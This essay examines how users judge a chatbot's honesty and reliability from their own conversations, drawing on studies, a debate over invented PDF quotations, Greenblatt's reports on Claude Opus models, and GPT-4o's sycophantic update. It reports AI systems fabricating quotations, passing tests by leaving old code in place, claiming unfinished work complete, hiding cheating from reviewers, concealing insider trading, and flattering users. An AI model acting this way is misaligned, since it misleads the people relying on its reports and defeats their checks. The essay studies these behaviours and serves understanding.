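# How users form beliefs about an AI system's honesty and safety from their own conversations

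## What a chatbot conversation is evidence of

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models. Companies train these statistical models first on very large collections of text, then on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026*; 24% said they use chatbots every day and another 25% said they use them less often. Searching for information is the most common use, but a fifth of adults use chatbots for medical advice and a tenth for emotional support.

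Frequent users of a chatbot form opinions about it, such as that it tells the truth, that it makes things up, or that it can handle a spreadsheet but not a train timetable. Researchers and developers publish tests of the same systems, but a user's own conversations are the easiest evidence to get. The conclusions those conversations can support depend on how a chatbot produces a reply and on what exactly the user is talking to.

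### One reply out of many

A language model generates text one token at a time, each token being a fragment about as long as a short word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early pick can affect everything that follows, so the same question may get a plain "yes" on one try and a "yes, but" on the next. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) describes this randomness as an intentional design feature that keeps the output from becoming degenerate or repetitive. Even when the software always picks the most likely token, replies are not fully repeatable. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how models summarise customer comments, cites several earlier experiments in which identical requests still produced different outputs under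 this setting.

How much a chatbot's answers vary between tries depends on the question. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 model configurations on moral questions about healthcare, asking each configuration every question ten times per condition. The models answered on a five-point or seven-point scale. A typical configuration gave its most common answer in 84% of tries on the most consistent question and 63% on the least consistent.

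Free text leaves more room for variation than a scale does. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took 270 questions about digital security that real users had asked a chatbot and collected ten replies to each from five models. The best scorer, GPT 5.5, gave good enough answers to 98% of the questions, as graded by three AI judges. Yet even on questions that the commercial models answered well on average, a model's replies to the same question sometimes differed in specificity, and some contradicted each other. Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models but had the lowest average quality, so getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that the answer is right.

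A user normally asks a question once, so she sees only one of the possible replies and can't tell from it what the others would have been. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* points out that even treating the odds of each reply as fixed is an assumption, because they may change over time.

### The deployed system and its context

The odds depend on the context, which is everything the model takes as input when it writes a reply. The context includes the user's latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation, hidden instructions from the company that runs the product, text from uploaded files, results from tools such as web search, and often stored notes about the user.

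In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind experiment by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the researchers put a summary of the person's earlier sessions in the chatbot's hidden instructions and updated it after each day. A second group's chatbot received a profile that a language model had written from the person's answers to a long survey. The control group's chatbot received neither. Two participants who typed the same sentence on the third day therefore gave the model different contexts, so it sampled its replies to them from different probability distributions.

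A chatbot user talks to a deployed system, which is a model together with its hidden instructions, tools, filters, memory and settings. Most published test scores come from the API, the channel through which programmers send requests to a model without the consumer product around it. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat window. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and results were slightly more repeatable. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the gap between two successive versions of the model, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4, when both were tested through the API.

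The companies do not disclose exactly which model version answers in the app, so part of the gap could come from slightly different models running in the app and the API. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions to their API requests, but this did not reliably close the gap. They had switched off memory and, where the product allowed it, tools, so a user who leaves those on may be talking to a system that differs even more from the one in the published tests.

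A chatbot can behave better or worse in the chat window than through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behaviour in conversations that could feed a user's delusions, found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the chat window than through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the differences were smaller, and the chat window produced more harmful behaviour. A user's own conversations therefore have one advantage over a published score, which is that they sample the product she uses, though only in her own contexts.

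### Honesty, accuracy, reliability and safety

Suppose a user uploads a PDF of an old magazine article and asks for three quotations from it. The file contains only scanned images of the pages, and the chatbot's tools fail to read it. The chatbot still gives three quotations in the right style and on the right subject, all made up. "The chatbot got it wrong" could mean at least four things here.

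Accuracy is whether a statement is true, regardless of how the system came to make it. Honesty means that the system does not give the user a picture of the world or of its own work that conflicts with what it has reason to believe. Reliability is how often the system does a given kind of task correctly. Safety, in everyday use, is how rarely the system's behaviour harms users or others or exceeds its permissions.

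| Word | Question about the three quotations | What the user can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Do these sentences appear in the article? | She can find out by reading the pages herself, which takes time. |
| Honesty | Does the reply present them as taken from the file although the attempt to read it failed? | Usually very little. Some products display a log of the system's steps, where the failure may show. |
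| Reliability | How often does the system quote correctly from scans like this one? | One try. She could repeat the request or upload other scans. |
| Safety | How often does such a reply hurt someone, for instance when a user publishes a false quotation? | Harm to herself, perhaps months later. Harm to other users, hardly ever. |

Small changes to the story show how honesty, accuracy and success at the task can differ. If the system had found the same article on a website and copied three sentences from it without saying that it could not read the upload, the quotations would be accurate, but the reply would fall short of honesty because it would give a false picture of the system's work. If a text-recognition tool had misread a smudged name and the reply had repeated the error, the reply would be honest but inaccurate. A reply that said the file was unreadable would be honest and accurate,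 but the system would still have failed to quote from the scan. On the screen, the first two replies would look just like successful ones.

People disagree about whether to call the invented quotations a lie. Some prefer "hallucination", the usual word for fluent output with no basis, and keep "lie" for deliberate deception. Under the definition of honesty above, whether the quotations were dishonest depends on whether the context contained a sign that the reading had failed, such as an error message or an empty result. The definition does not require an intention, which nobody can observe from a chat window. If the tool returned garbled text that looked like a success, it is much less clear whether the quotations were dishonest.

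Reliability and safety differ from accuracy in another way, because both are rates, and a rate needs a stated set of conversations. The same holds for the misbehaviour rate, which is the share of replies, over such a set, that show a defined fault. Write f(c) for the chance that a reply in context c shows the fault, and w(c) for the share of conversations that have that context. The misbehaviour rate is then

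r = Σ w(c) × f(c),

with the sum running over all the contexts in the set. Take some invented numbers for a system that makes up quotations in 30% of conversations about unreadable scans and in 0.1% of all others. Someone who uploads such a scan in one conversation out of 200 faces a rate of 0.005 × 0.3 + 0.995 × 0.001, or about 0.25%. For a historian who uploads scans in half of her conversations the rate is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.001, about 15%. Both use the same system, and both could describe their experience of it correctly while disagreeing about whether it makes things up.

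### From conversation to belief

Between a chat and an opinion about the chatbot lie five steps, and the evidence can go astray at each of them.

1. The user chooses what to ask. People tend to ask for what they need and what they expect the chatbot to manage, so the tasks on which it fails may never come up.
2. She receives one reply. It may be an unusually good or an unusually bad draw.
3. She judges the reply, often without checking it. A false answer that reads well then goes down as a success.
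4. She remembers some of her conversations and forgets others. If the striking ones stay with her and the dull ones fade, the share of failures in her memory can end up above or below the true share.
5. She generalises to other tasks and other users. Their contexts may have quite different misbehaviour rates from hers.

At the third step, people apply habits they learned from dealing with other people. *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, calls the resulting beliefs a "Theory of Machine", meaning a user's working idea of what a system knows, what it can do and how it will behave next. The article describes an experiment in which participants made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. Some saw only a number, others also got an explanation, and a third group could ask for one. Participants gave the advice more weight when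 they got an explanation or could ask for one, but less when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor. Judging advice by its explanation is sensible with a human adviser, but a chatbot's explanation comes from the same model as its advice, so a good explanation is not an independent check on the number.

Users' opinions of a chatbot can also improve through repeated use alone. In the five-day trial that Akbulut and colleagues ran, participants rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful with each session, and felt closer to it. The increases were small, about 0.14 of a scale point per session for competence, but they appeared in all three groups at a similar rate. The control group's chatbot kept no information from one day to the next, so its rising ratings cannot be due to the system learning about the user over the week. Participants may have learned to ask better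 questions and received better answers, which would justify part of the rise. Familiarity may also have raised the ratings. The trial cannot separate these two explanations, and people can check little relationship advice within a week.

### Two hundred conversations and no noticed lie

A hypothetical woman has had 200 conversations with one chatbot over about a year, with memory switched on. She has mostly asked for help with emails and recipes and for explanations of the news and letters from her insurer, and a few times she has asked about her health. She has checked roughly one answer in ten. A handful were wrong, but the chatbot apologised and gave a better answer when she pointed this out, so she considered these ordinary mistakes. She has never caught it in a lie, and she tells her friends that it is honest.

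Her record is evidence from the system she depends on, and it covers the kinds of task she cares about. But it would include only lies she noticed, and she did not check most of the replies. Even if she had checked every one, a fault that appears in one conversation in a thousand would probably not have appeared in her 200. She has also never uploaded an unreadable scan. Can she conclude that the chatbot has been honest with her so far, that it will still be honest with her next year, or that it is honest with the historian too?

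## Five views on what personal experience shows

Two people with long experience of the same chatbot could give opposite advice to a woman who has had 200 conversations with it. One might tell her that it is honest, because his year with it went much like hers. The other, who has used it for harder work, might warn her that it misleads him every day. People who study chatbots disagree about how much either person's experience shows. Some trust experienced users to notice faults that published tests miss. Others think users react mostly to a chatbot's manner. A third group would set personal experience aside and count faults in a sample of conversations that matches real use.

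### Own use shows that the systems are honest

Some people who know the technology well defend the woman's conclusion. In November 2025, an AI safety researcher argued in an online debate that current models were largely doing what their developers, and usually their users, wanted. His evidence came partly from experiments and partly from talking to the models, which struck him as nice and somewhat naive. He observed that harder training had made them both more capable and better at following intentions. He did not claim certainty, and he invited others to criticize his argument.

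His main point about honesty was that ordinary instructions rarely make a current model dishonest. To get deception, researchers have to retrain the model or build a scenario in which the user seems to want deception. In one scenario, a model plays a trader at an investment firm. One fellow trader tips it off about an unannounced merger, and another says that everyone is counting on the model. The model buys the shares and then hides the reason. The researcher compared it to a subordinate who acts on what a manager wants but will not say openly. The experimenters also varied the hidden instructions. Strong discouragement reduced the rate of misconduct to nearly 0%, while strong encouragement raised it to nearly 100%. He took this to mean that the model had no dishonest aim of its own and would behave once somebody told it clearly what to do.

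He also relied on what models write when nobody is pressing them to look good. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and the reasoning he had read was mostly honest. He said that when someone asks a model whether it cheated on a task, it generally says that it did and that this was wrong.

A commenter in the same debate said that models rarely lie to him, partly because he tries to ask questions they can answer truthfully, as a courteous person avoids setting traps for others. He also counts a false statement as a lie only if the speaker knows the truth and withholds it for some purpose, and few of the false things he gets from models look like that to him. By his definition, a grandmother confused by illness isn't lying when she says something false, and neither is a man who absent-mindedly gives the wrong weight at a licence office. He conceded that a critic might find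 this reading too optimistic, or suspect that he simply believes the falsehoods.

His record is good evidence about his own future use, since someone who keeps asking the same system the same kinds of question will probably keep getting the same kinds of answer. But both of his habits lower the number of lies he counts, however the system behaves. Because he asks only what a model can answer, his record leaves out the contexts in which models often invent things. Because he counts only lies that have a purpose, it also leaves out some cases that are dishonest under the definition used here, which doesn't require intention. The trading experiment suggests that clear instructions can keep a model honest, but also that other instructions can make it deceive almost every time, and chatbot users normally can't see the hidden instructions.

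### One PDF, several answers

Another participant found the claim about honesty baffling. He replied that models lie to him every day. He said they make up quotations, pretend that search results support what they have already told him, and disable a program's failing tests before reporting that the program works. When asked for an example, he shared a ChatGPT conversation much like the story of the scanned magazine article. He had uploaded a large PDF and asked for quotations, and he said basically all of them were invented.

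The researcher who had started the debate downloaded the same PDF and pasted in the same request. He and others tried it under several settings.

| Version of ChatGPT | What the user got | Did the user learn that the system could not read the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation, with the slower "Thinking" model | Invented quotations, and more of them when he insisted on real ones | No |
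| Free version | No quotations | Yes, at once |
| Paid version, automatic choice of model | One very short quotation that does appear in the PDF | Only after he asked for a longer one |
| Paid version, "Thinking" model chosen by hand | Short quotations that do appear in the PDF but came from the web | No |

In the last of these trials, the model's visible reasoning showed that it failed to extract text from the scanned pages and then searched the web for another copy of the article. The quotations were accurate, but the reply did not tell the user that he should supply a readable file, which would have helped him most. A commenter who works for the developer agreed that the model should have given a warning.

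Although the argument was about invented quotations, that commenter had also run the request himself and posted the quotations he got, admitting that he had not checked whether they were real. The man who had made the original complaint could not easily check them either, because he had no text-recognition program at hand. He wrote that they looked plausible to him, and that this was the issue.

The participants could not agree on what to call the original reply. One argued that "hallucination" explains it fully. A model that invents a weather service's result will produce something that looks like a weather report, and a model that invents quotations will likewise produce ones that look like those the user hoped for, without any wish to deceive him. The complainant answered that the model had probably recognized that it had failed to read the file and had not said so, and that "lying" was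 the better guide to what such systems would do next. He was willing to bet that the model's hidden reasoning would support him, but nobody in the exchange had access to it.

The trials tested each setting only once or twice, so they can't show whether the different outcomes came from the settings or from chance. They do show that one person can honestly report a conversation and another can honestly fail to reproduce it without either being mistaken. The researcher called the case "a bit of an update", though he still thought it closer to fumbling than to strategic deception.

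### Own use shows that the systems mislead

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described a much worse experience in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. "Misaligned" is the field's word for a system that does not really try to do what it is supposed to do. Greenblatt had mostly used Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor. He reported that they often oversold their results, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He also reported that on very hard tasks they quite commonly cheated without making this clear in their reports.

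In one of Greenblatt's examples, he wanted a program converted to a different way of running several jobs at once. Opus 4.5 wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because they were still testing the old code. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it had not.

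His other cases are similar. A model ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors. Another model merged several attempts at raising a score and described them to him without mentioning that one had got its high score by blatant cheating. He spent time improving the merged version before he found out. He also built a safeguard that let a model stop only after it had output a sentence saying it had completed the task thoroughly, but the model sometimes output the sentence when it was false.

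In each case the first report looked like success, and he found the fault only when he checked the work or asked a pointed question. This is his strongest argument against relying on a clean record like the woman's, because a user who trusted the same reports would remember good work. Using a second AI model as a reviewer helped him only partly. Reviewers found more when he told them what kind of cheating to look for, but a persuasive write-up often misled them, and runs with cheating could look better than runs that had achieved more.

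Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct, clear and obviously intentional lie, and he doubts that they are sabotaging anything. He speculates that training has taught them to make their work look successful. People or programs grade a model's work during training. When the grader cannot tell finished work from work that only looks finished, both earn the same reward, and the second is often easier to produce. Still, he wrote that he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest".

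He also says that his use is not typical. He gives models tasks at the edge of their ability, often ones that are hard to check, and lets them run for a long time without supervision. On some kinds of such tasks, he saw cheating in well over half of the attempts, but he was not sure how far this applies to other kinds. He expects fewer such problems for people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming. His post is therefore compatible with another user seeing almost no problems in a year of asking for help with emails and recipes.

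In the discussion under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company praised the post and did not dispute any of its specific claims, but objected that it left out the good news. He wrote that current models do not scheme against the people who oversee them or pursue power across many situations, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed on the last point but was less sure that models never take steps to cover up their mistakes. The two had seen similar behaviour, but the employee compared the models with the dangerous systems that safety researchers had feared, while Greenblatt compared them with a trustworthy colleague.

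Another commenter reported that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something in his code and then described the failing test as an old problem, almost always without checking. Another had found this kind of behavior much worse in Claude than in OpenAI's models, where it improved and then worsened again from one release to the next. A commenter also questioned the comparison with a colleague, arguing that an employee who makes the same misleading claim a hundred times is dishonest, but if a hundred new employees each make it once and learn from it, nobody concludes that young people are pathological. This objection concerns only the label, and Greenblatt's observations still hold because his work suffered just as much either way.

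All of this concerns particular models, and newer ones have since been released. On tasks as hard for the new models as his had been for the old, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He thought it would very likely persist on tasks where even experts struggle to check the result. He also guessed, from published documents alone, that Anthropic's more capable Mythos Preview was only somewhat better behaved.

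Later evidence is mixed. One commenter noted that Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.7 claimed improvements in many of the behaviours Greenblatt had described. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's test report on a later model, reports that honesty had improved again. But Anthropic's Opus 4.7 report spent ten pages on faults in Mythos Preview, and *Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo* finds that these resemble the faults in Greenblatt's account. The company employee pointed out that they came from varying versions of the model, not necessarily the final one. The claims of improvement rest on the developer's own tests, and Greenblatt's complaint was partly that such tests had led him to expect better behaviour than he got. His verdict was on Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so it can't confirm or refute claims about later models.

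### Experienced users notice what tests miss

Greenblatt's complaint about test reports is common among technical users. Many of them judge a new model by trying it on their own tasks and assessing the answers by their own criteria, a practice known as vibe-testing. Its defenders say that standard tests use the same questions and scoring for everyone, so they can miss what matters to a particular person. They do not claim that a user's impressions are precise.

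For *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, recruited through social media, about how they vibe-test models. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had used one that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. When asked how they judge answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their way of working. These percentages are weak evidence about the public. Nearly half the respondents were experts in AI or machine learning, nearly all the others had technical backgrounds, and 92% used AI tools daily. People who test models are also likely to be overrepresented among those who volunteer for a survey about it.

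The team also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and video reviews. Reviewers adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answers. For example, a reviewer might ask a model to explain something to a beginner, then rate how easy the explanation is to follow. The team wanted to know whether adapting the questions and the criteria in this way can change which model is rated higher.

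The researchers wrote descriptions of four imaginary programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer. A language model then rewrote 100 problems from each of two standard coding tests as each programmer might phrase them. Two models answered the rewritten problems, and other language models judged the answers from that programmer's point of view. If only one answer was correct, it won. Otherwise the judges compared qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by the programmer's preferences. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without adding anything personal.

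One of the pairings set GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model from the same company. On one of the two coding tests, GPT-5.1 won the following shares of comparisons:

| Imaginary user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Personal rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

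On the original problems, GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while the smaller model wrote long, tutor-like answers that the judges thought a beginner would prefer. When the request itself sounded like a beginner's, GPT-5.1 won most of the comparisons. Neutral rewording changed little, so rewording alone does not explain the shift. Personal rewording changed the results much less when two Qwen models were compared.

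These reversals depend on judgments made by language models. Six graduate students checked 32 comparisons, and on the original problems they agreed with the automated judges 89% of the time. Only eight of the 32 used personal rewordings, and agreement on those was low, so Itzhak and colleagues call that part inconclusive. The experiment also did not measure safety or whether answers stayed stable over repeated tries. It supports the claim that which model is more useful can vary from person to person, but it did not test whether an experienced user can sense that a model is dishonest or unsafe.

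OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is more relevant to that question. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. According to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI released the update on 25 April, withdrew it three days later and published an explanation on 2 May.

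In that explanation, OpenAI said its "offline" evaluations, which score a model's answers before the public gets it, had generally looked good. The A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, had also looked good. Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

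Willison (2025), who blogs about language models, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake in the ChatGPT sycophancy update to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. OpenAI came to a similar conclusion, writing that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measurements (reproduced in techyes, *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*).

OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy in versions it was about to deploy. On another reading, then, the episode doesn't show that the testers' unease was better than measurement at detecting the fault. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, whose author had worked with a team that built tests of model behaviour, concludes that the company had not run the right tests. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing either, and some experts were more concerned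 about the change in tone and style.

A single success also doesn't show how often intuition is wrong. Judging how far to trust a feeling that a model is "off" requires knowing how often testers have that feeling about models that turn out to be fine. The newsletter Interconnects credits OpenAI's testers with sensing the problem but describes how hard such judgements are. Odd models are common during development, and testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. A company that delayed a release whenever testers felt vaguely uneasy might delay many harmless models.

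### Impressions follow manner more than conduct

The GPT-4o episode can also be read as evidence against relying on personal experience. Users in the A/B test had used the sycophantic model themselves, and on the whole they liked it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, said the company had not been nuanced enough in how it incorporated user feedback. If people reward a model for pleasing them, their good impression of it comes partly from being pleased.

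Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that people judge chatbots much as they judge other people. Operators of factory machines learn to trust them through training, set procedures and long observation, and they usually know what a machine can't do. Chatbot users lack this preparation, so they rely on social habits. They take a knowledgeable tone as a sign of authority and friendly wording as a sign of good intentions. They also let one attractive quality, such as politeness, influence their judgement of everything else, which psychologists call the halo effect.

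Four things, on this account, produce trust in a chatbot:

- Fluent and coherent language, which people take as a sign of intelligence and reliability.
- Social cues such as apparent empathy, which make users less critical.
- Quick, confident and consistent responses, which create an expectation of reliability even where nobody has verified the answers.
- Ease of use, including the experience that the chatbot gets things done.

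A chatbot can have all four and still be wrong or conceal a failure. Gulati and Oliver add that more openness might reduce trust. A company that tells users about error rates and its use of their data makes its product more trustworthy in the sense regulators care about, but it may also weaken the impression of competence that made people comfortable with the product.

Gulati and Oliver suggest thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson. A good salesperson listens, adapts to the customer and knows the product, and the customer goes home feeling understood. She can't tell from any of this whether the product was right for her, because the firm sets the salesperson's goals. A chatbot has much the same manner, and the company that deploys it sets its objectives, which can include keeping users engaged or collecting data. Unlike a human seller, it also bears no moral responsibility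 for the outcome. Gulati and Oliver cite OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT as a reason this conflict of interest is becoming more pressing.

On this view, the woman's year of pleasant conversations was bound to make her trust the chatbot, whether or not it deserved trust. The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues would fit this view, since people came to rate even a chatbot without memory as more competent. Greenblatt's reports also fit, because the misleading summaries he received were well presented.

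In the essay, Gulati and Oliver argue from earlier research and ran no experiment. They call for studies that would measure the gap between how trustworthy chatbots seem and how trustworthy they are. One item in their list of causes looks more like evidence than bias. If a chatbot has helped someone fix a dozen spreadsheets and the spreadsheets work, she has good reason to trust it with the next one, even if she has no idea how it fixes them. The argument is strongest where the user has no comparable results to check, as with advice about a relationship or an explanation of a subject she doesn't know. If manner matters as much as Gulati and Oliver think, a curt chatbot with an irritating style should also get less trust than its answers deserve.

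### Only a representative sample yields a rate

None of the views so far establishes how often a given system misleads its users. Neither the contented commenter nor Greenblatt can tell from his own experience, because the commenter avoids questions that cause trouble and Greenblatt seeks out tasks that cause a lot of it. Combining many such reports would not help, because nobody knows how many uneventful conversations went unreported for each one.

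People who hold that only measurement can answer the question would first define the fault precisely enough that two judges would usually agree on whether a reply shows it. They would then draw a representative sample of conversations, in which each kind appears about as often as it does in real use. The share of faulty replies in the sample estimates the misbehaviour rate, with a margin of error that depends on the sample's size. Before releasing a model, a developer can use deployment simulation, which means replaying the openings of past real conversations to the new model and counting the faults in its next replies.

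This procedure addresses several weaknesses of personal experience. The sample includes people who ask about things the woman never would. The judges can look for faults in replies that pleased the user. Dull conversations, which people rarely post about, count as much as shocking ones. If OpenAI had defined sycophancy as a fault and counted it this way before April 2025, it would have had a number to weigh against the favourable reactions in the A/B test.

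As with the historian and her scans, the number would hold only for the mix of conversations behind it, which can change over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system shows some fault in 0.5% of ordinary chats and in 25% of long tasks with tools. If long tasks make up 2% of all conversations, the overall rate is 0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.25, or about 1%. If their share rises to 10% a year later, the rate becomes 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 3%, although the system has not changed. Neither figure describes the woman, who never gives the system long tasks, or someone like Greenblatt, who uses it almost entirely for them.

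How often a model cheats depends on the tasks it is given. The Redwood Research post cites a cheating rate of about 20% for Mythos Preview on programming tasks that are impossible to do properly, even with clear instructions not to cheat. That is a lot of cheating on those tasks, but it is not an estimate of how often the model cheats in general, since most people seldom give it impossible tasks.

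Greenblatt also raises a problem for measurement. The faults he describes appear mostly on tasks at the limit of what a model can do, and that limit moves with every new model. A fixed set of tasks gets easier as models improve, so the measured rate of faults can fall while a user who always works at the limit notices no change. A supporter of measurement can reply that researchers should sample tasks by their difficulty for the model being tested, but somebody has to notice the problem before anyone designs such a sample. Sampling also can't reveal a fault that no one has defined or that the judges can't recognise, and Greenblatt's AI reviewers often failed to recognise the faults he describes.

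### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The commenter who says models rarely lie to him might call a reply a mistake, while the one who says they lie daily might call the same reply a lie. But five disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definitions.

The views differ on how far to generalise. The researcher who trusts the models thinks the conduct he has seen reflects a disposition that should show up elsewhere, whereas those who favour measurement would extend a result only to conditions like those of the sample. Greenblatt takes a position between these two, warning that his use is untypical but expecting similar faults wherever work is hard to check. A few good or bad answers are better evidence about the next task when a system's abilities and faults are spread more evenly across tasks.

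The views also differ on whether users can tell honesty from pleasantness. Vibe-testers believe an experienced person can feel when something is wrong. Gulati and Oliver doubt that ordinary users can. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers and the users in its A/B tests gave the company opposite signals about the same model.

People also disagree about whether it is a problem that users choose their own tasks. Everyone in the PDF debate had done so, and a person's politeness towards the model or taste for hard problems can determine which faults they encounter. Vibe-testers see this selection as the merit of personal experience because it covers the tasks they care about, but anyone who wants to know about other users has to treat it as a bias.

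Sample size matters most when a fault is rare. Greenblatt did not need a large sample to notice a fault that occurred in half of his hardest tasks, but nearly everyone who relies on personal experience, however attentive, would miss one that appears once in several thousand conversations.

The last question is whether an AI system's behaviour is stable enough for any record of it, personal or official, to remain valid. Given the same PDF, a system made an admission under one setting and invented things under another. A GPT-4o update changed ChatGPT's manner within days, and Greenblatt expects his own description to go out of date.

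## How people predict a chatbot's reliability from a few answers

A user who has seen a chatbot write a good letter to her insurer may wonder whether she can also trust it with the sums in her tax return. If she checked them herself, the chatbot would save her little work, so she usually guesses from what it has already got right or wrong. Experiments on such guesses deal mostly with accuracy, because researchers can judge whether an answer is correct more easily than whether it is honest. A few good answers are weaker evidence of honesty than of accuracy, and these experiments do not show how often people who infer honesty from them are right.

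### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the habit behind such guesses the human generalization function. They write it as

b(x | x′, f),

which stands for a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after she has seen its answer to another question, x′. The belief is a number between 0 and 1. If she gave a model a 60% chance of solving a chemistry problem, then saw it fail on another one and lowered her estimate to 40%, her belief went from 0.6 to 0.4, an update of −0.2.

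To measure such updates, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions. The survey did not name any particular model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models. One test has exam questions in subjects from law to mathematics, and the other has puzzles meant to be hard for models.

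In a trial run with randomly chosen pairs, most estimates did not change. The researchers therefore collected the data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and they favoured those pairs in the next stage. They ended up with 18,972 examples.

The updates were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed most people's estimates and one that did not, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time. A formula that used only whether the first answer was correct was right 60% of the time. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 69%, still below BERT's accuracy, so people also respond to similarities that cut across the test's categories.

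People revise their expectations of a chatbot more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For randomly chosen pairs of questions, BERT predicted an update 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because BERT was trained on data with a high share of updates, but the difference matches the pattern in the survey. The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. BERT predicts that people will learn little about a model's chances on a hard chemistry question when it gets an easy question about colours right, but that they are more likely to revise their view when it gets the easy question wrong. One participant explained a change of mind by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

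It is sensible to expect that a person who fails an easy task will also fail harder ones. A student who can't add fractions, for example, will probably fail at calculus. The same reasoning works for a chatbot only to the extent that the tasks people find hard are also hard for the chatbot.

### How a better model can do worse in use

The weights w(c) in the formula for the misbehaviour rate are the share of conversations with each context. A user who chooses tasks based on her beliefs about a model partly sets those weights, and she may set them differently for two models.

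Suppose, with invented figures, that a user has two types of task, X and Y. Model A is right on 90% of X and 20% of Y. Model B is better at both, with 95% of X and 40% of Y. A fails so often on Y that she soon uses it only for X, and 10% of the answers she gets are wrong. B succeeds often enough that she uses it equally for both types, and 32.5% of the answers she gets are wrong (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60%).

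Part of the problem is that she gets less warning from B. If she tries each model on two Y tasks, the probability of failing both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% for A but only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% for B. She also doesn't have to misjudge B by much to end up with more errors than before, because her error rate exceeds the 10% she had with A once Y tasks make up more than one-eleventh of what she gives B.

Whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. With 100 tasks of each type, she gets 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones from A, and 135 right and 65 wrong from B. If the Y tasks would otherwise go undone, B gives her 45 more right answers and 55 more wrong ones. She gains as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than about four-fifths of the benefit from a right one. That may hold for recipe ideas but not for doses of medicine.

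Vafa and colleagues prove that a weaker model can outperform a better one under some pattern of use, even if the better model correctly answers every question the weaker one does. This holds whenever the better model fails on at least one question and the weaker model succeeds on at least one. The proof uses a hypothetical user who asks the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer, so it shows that the reversal is possible but not how common it is.

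To look for the reversal in real models, the researchers put sampled questions to eight of them and compared the answers with the beliefs that people would have formed beforehand. They estimated those beliefs with BERT. Their score rewards belief in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, an answer scores

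y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where α is the weight on wrong answers. A cautious user has a high α and will rely on the model only if her belief b is at least α / (1 + α). An α of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and an α of 99 gives one of 99%. The researchers then scaled the average so that it lies between 0 and 1. Three of the eight models scored as follows:

| Model | Threshold 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
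|---|---|---|---|---|
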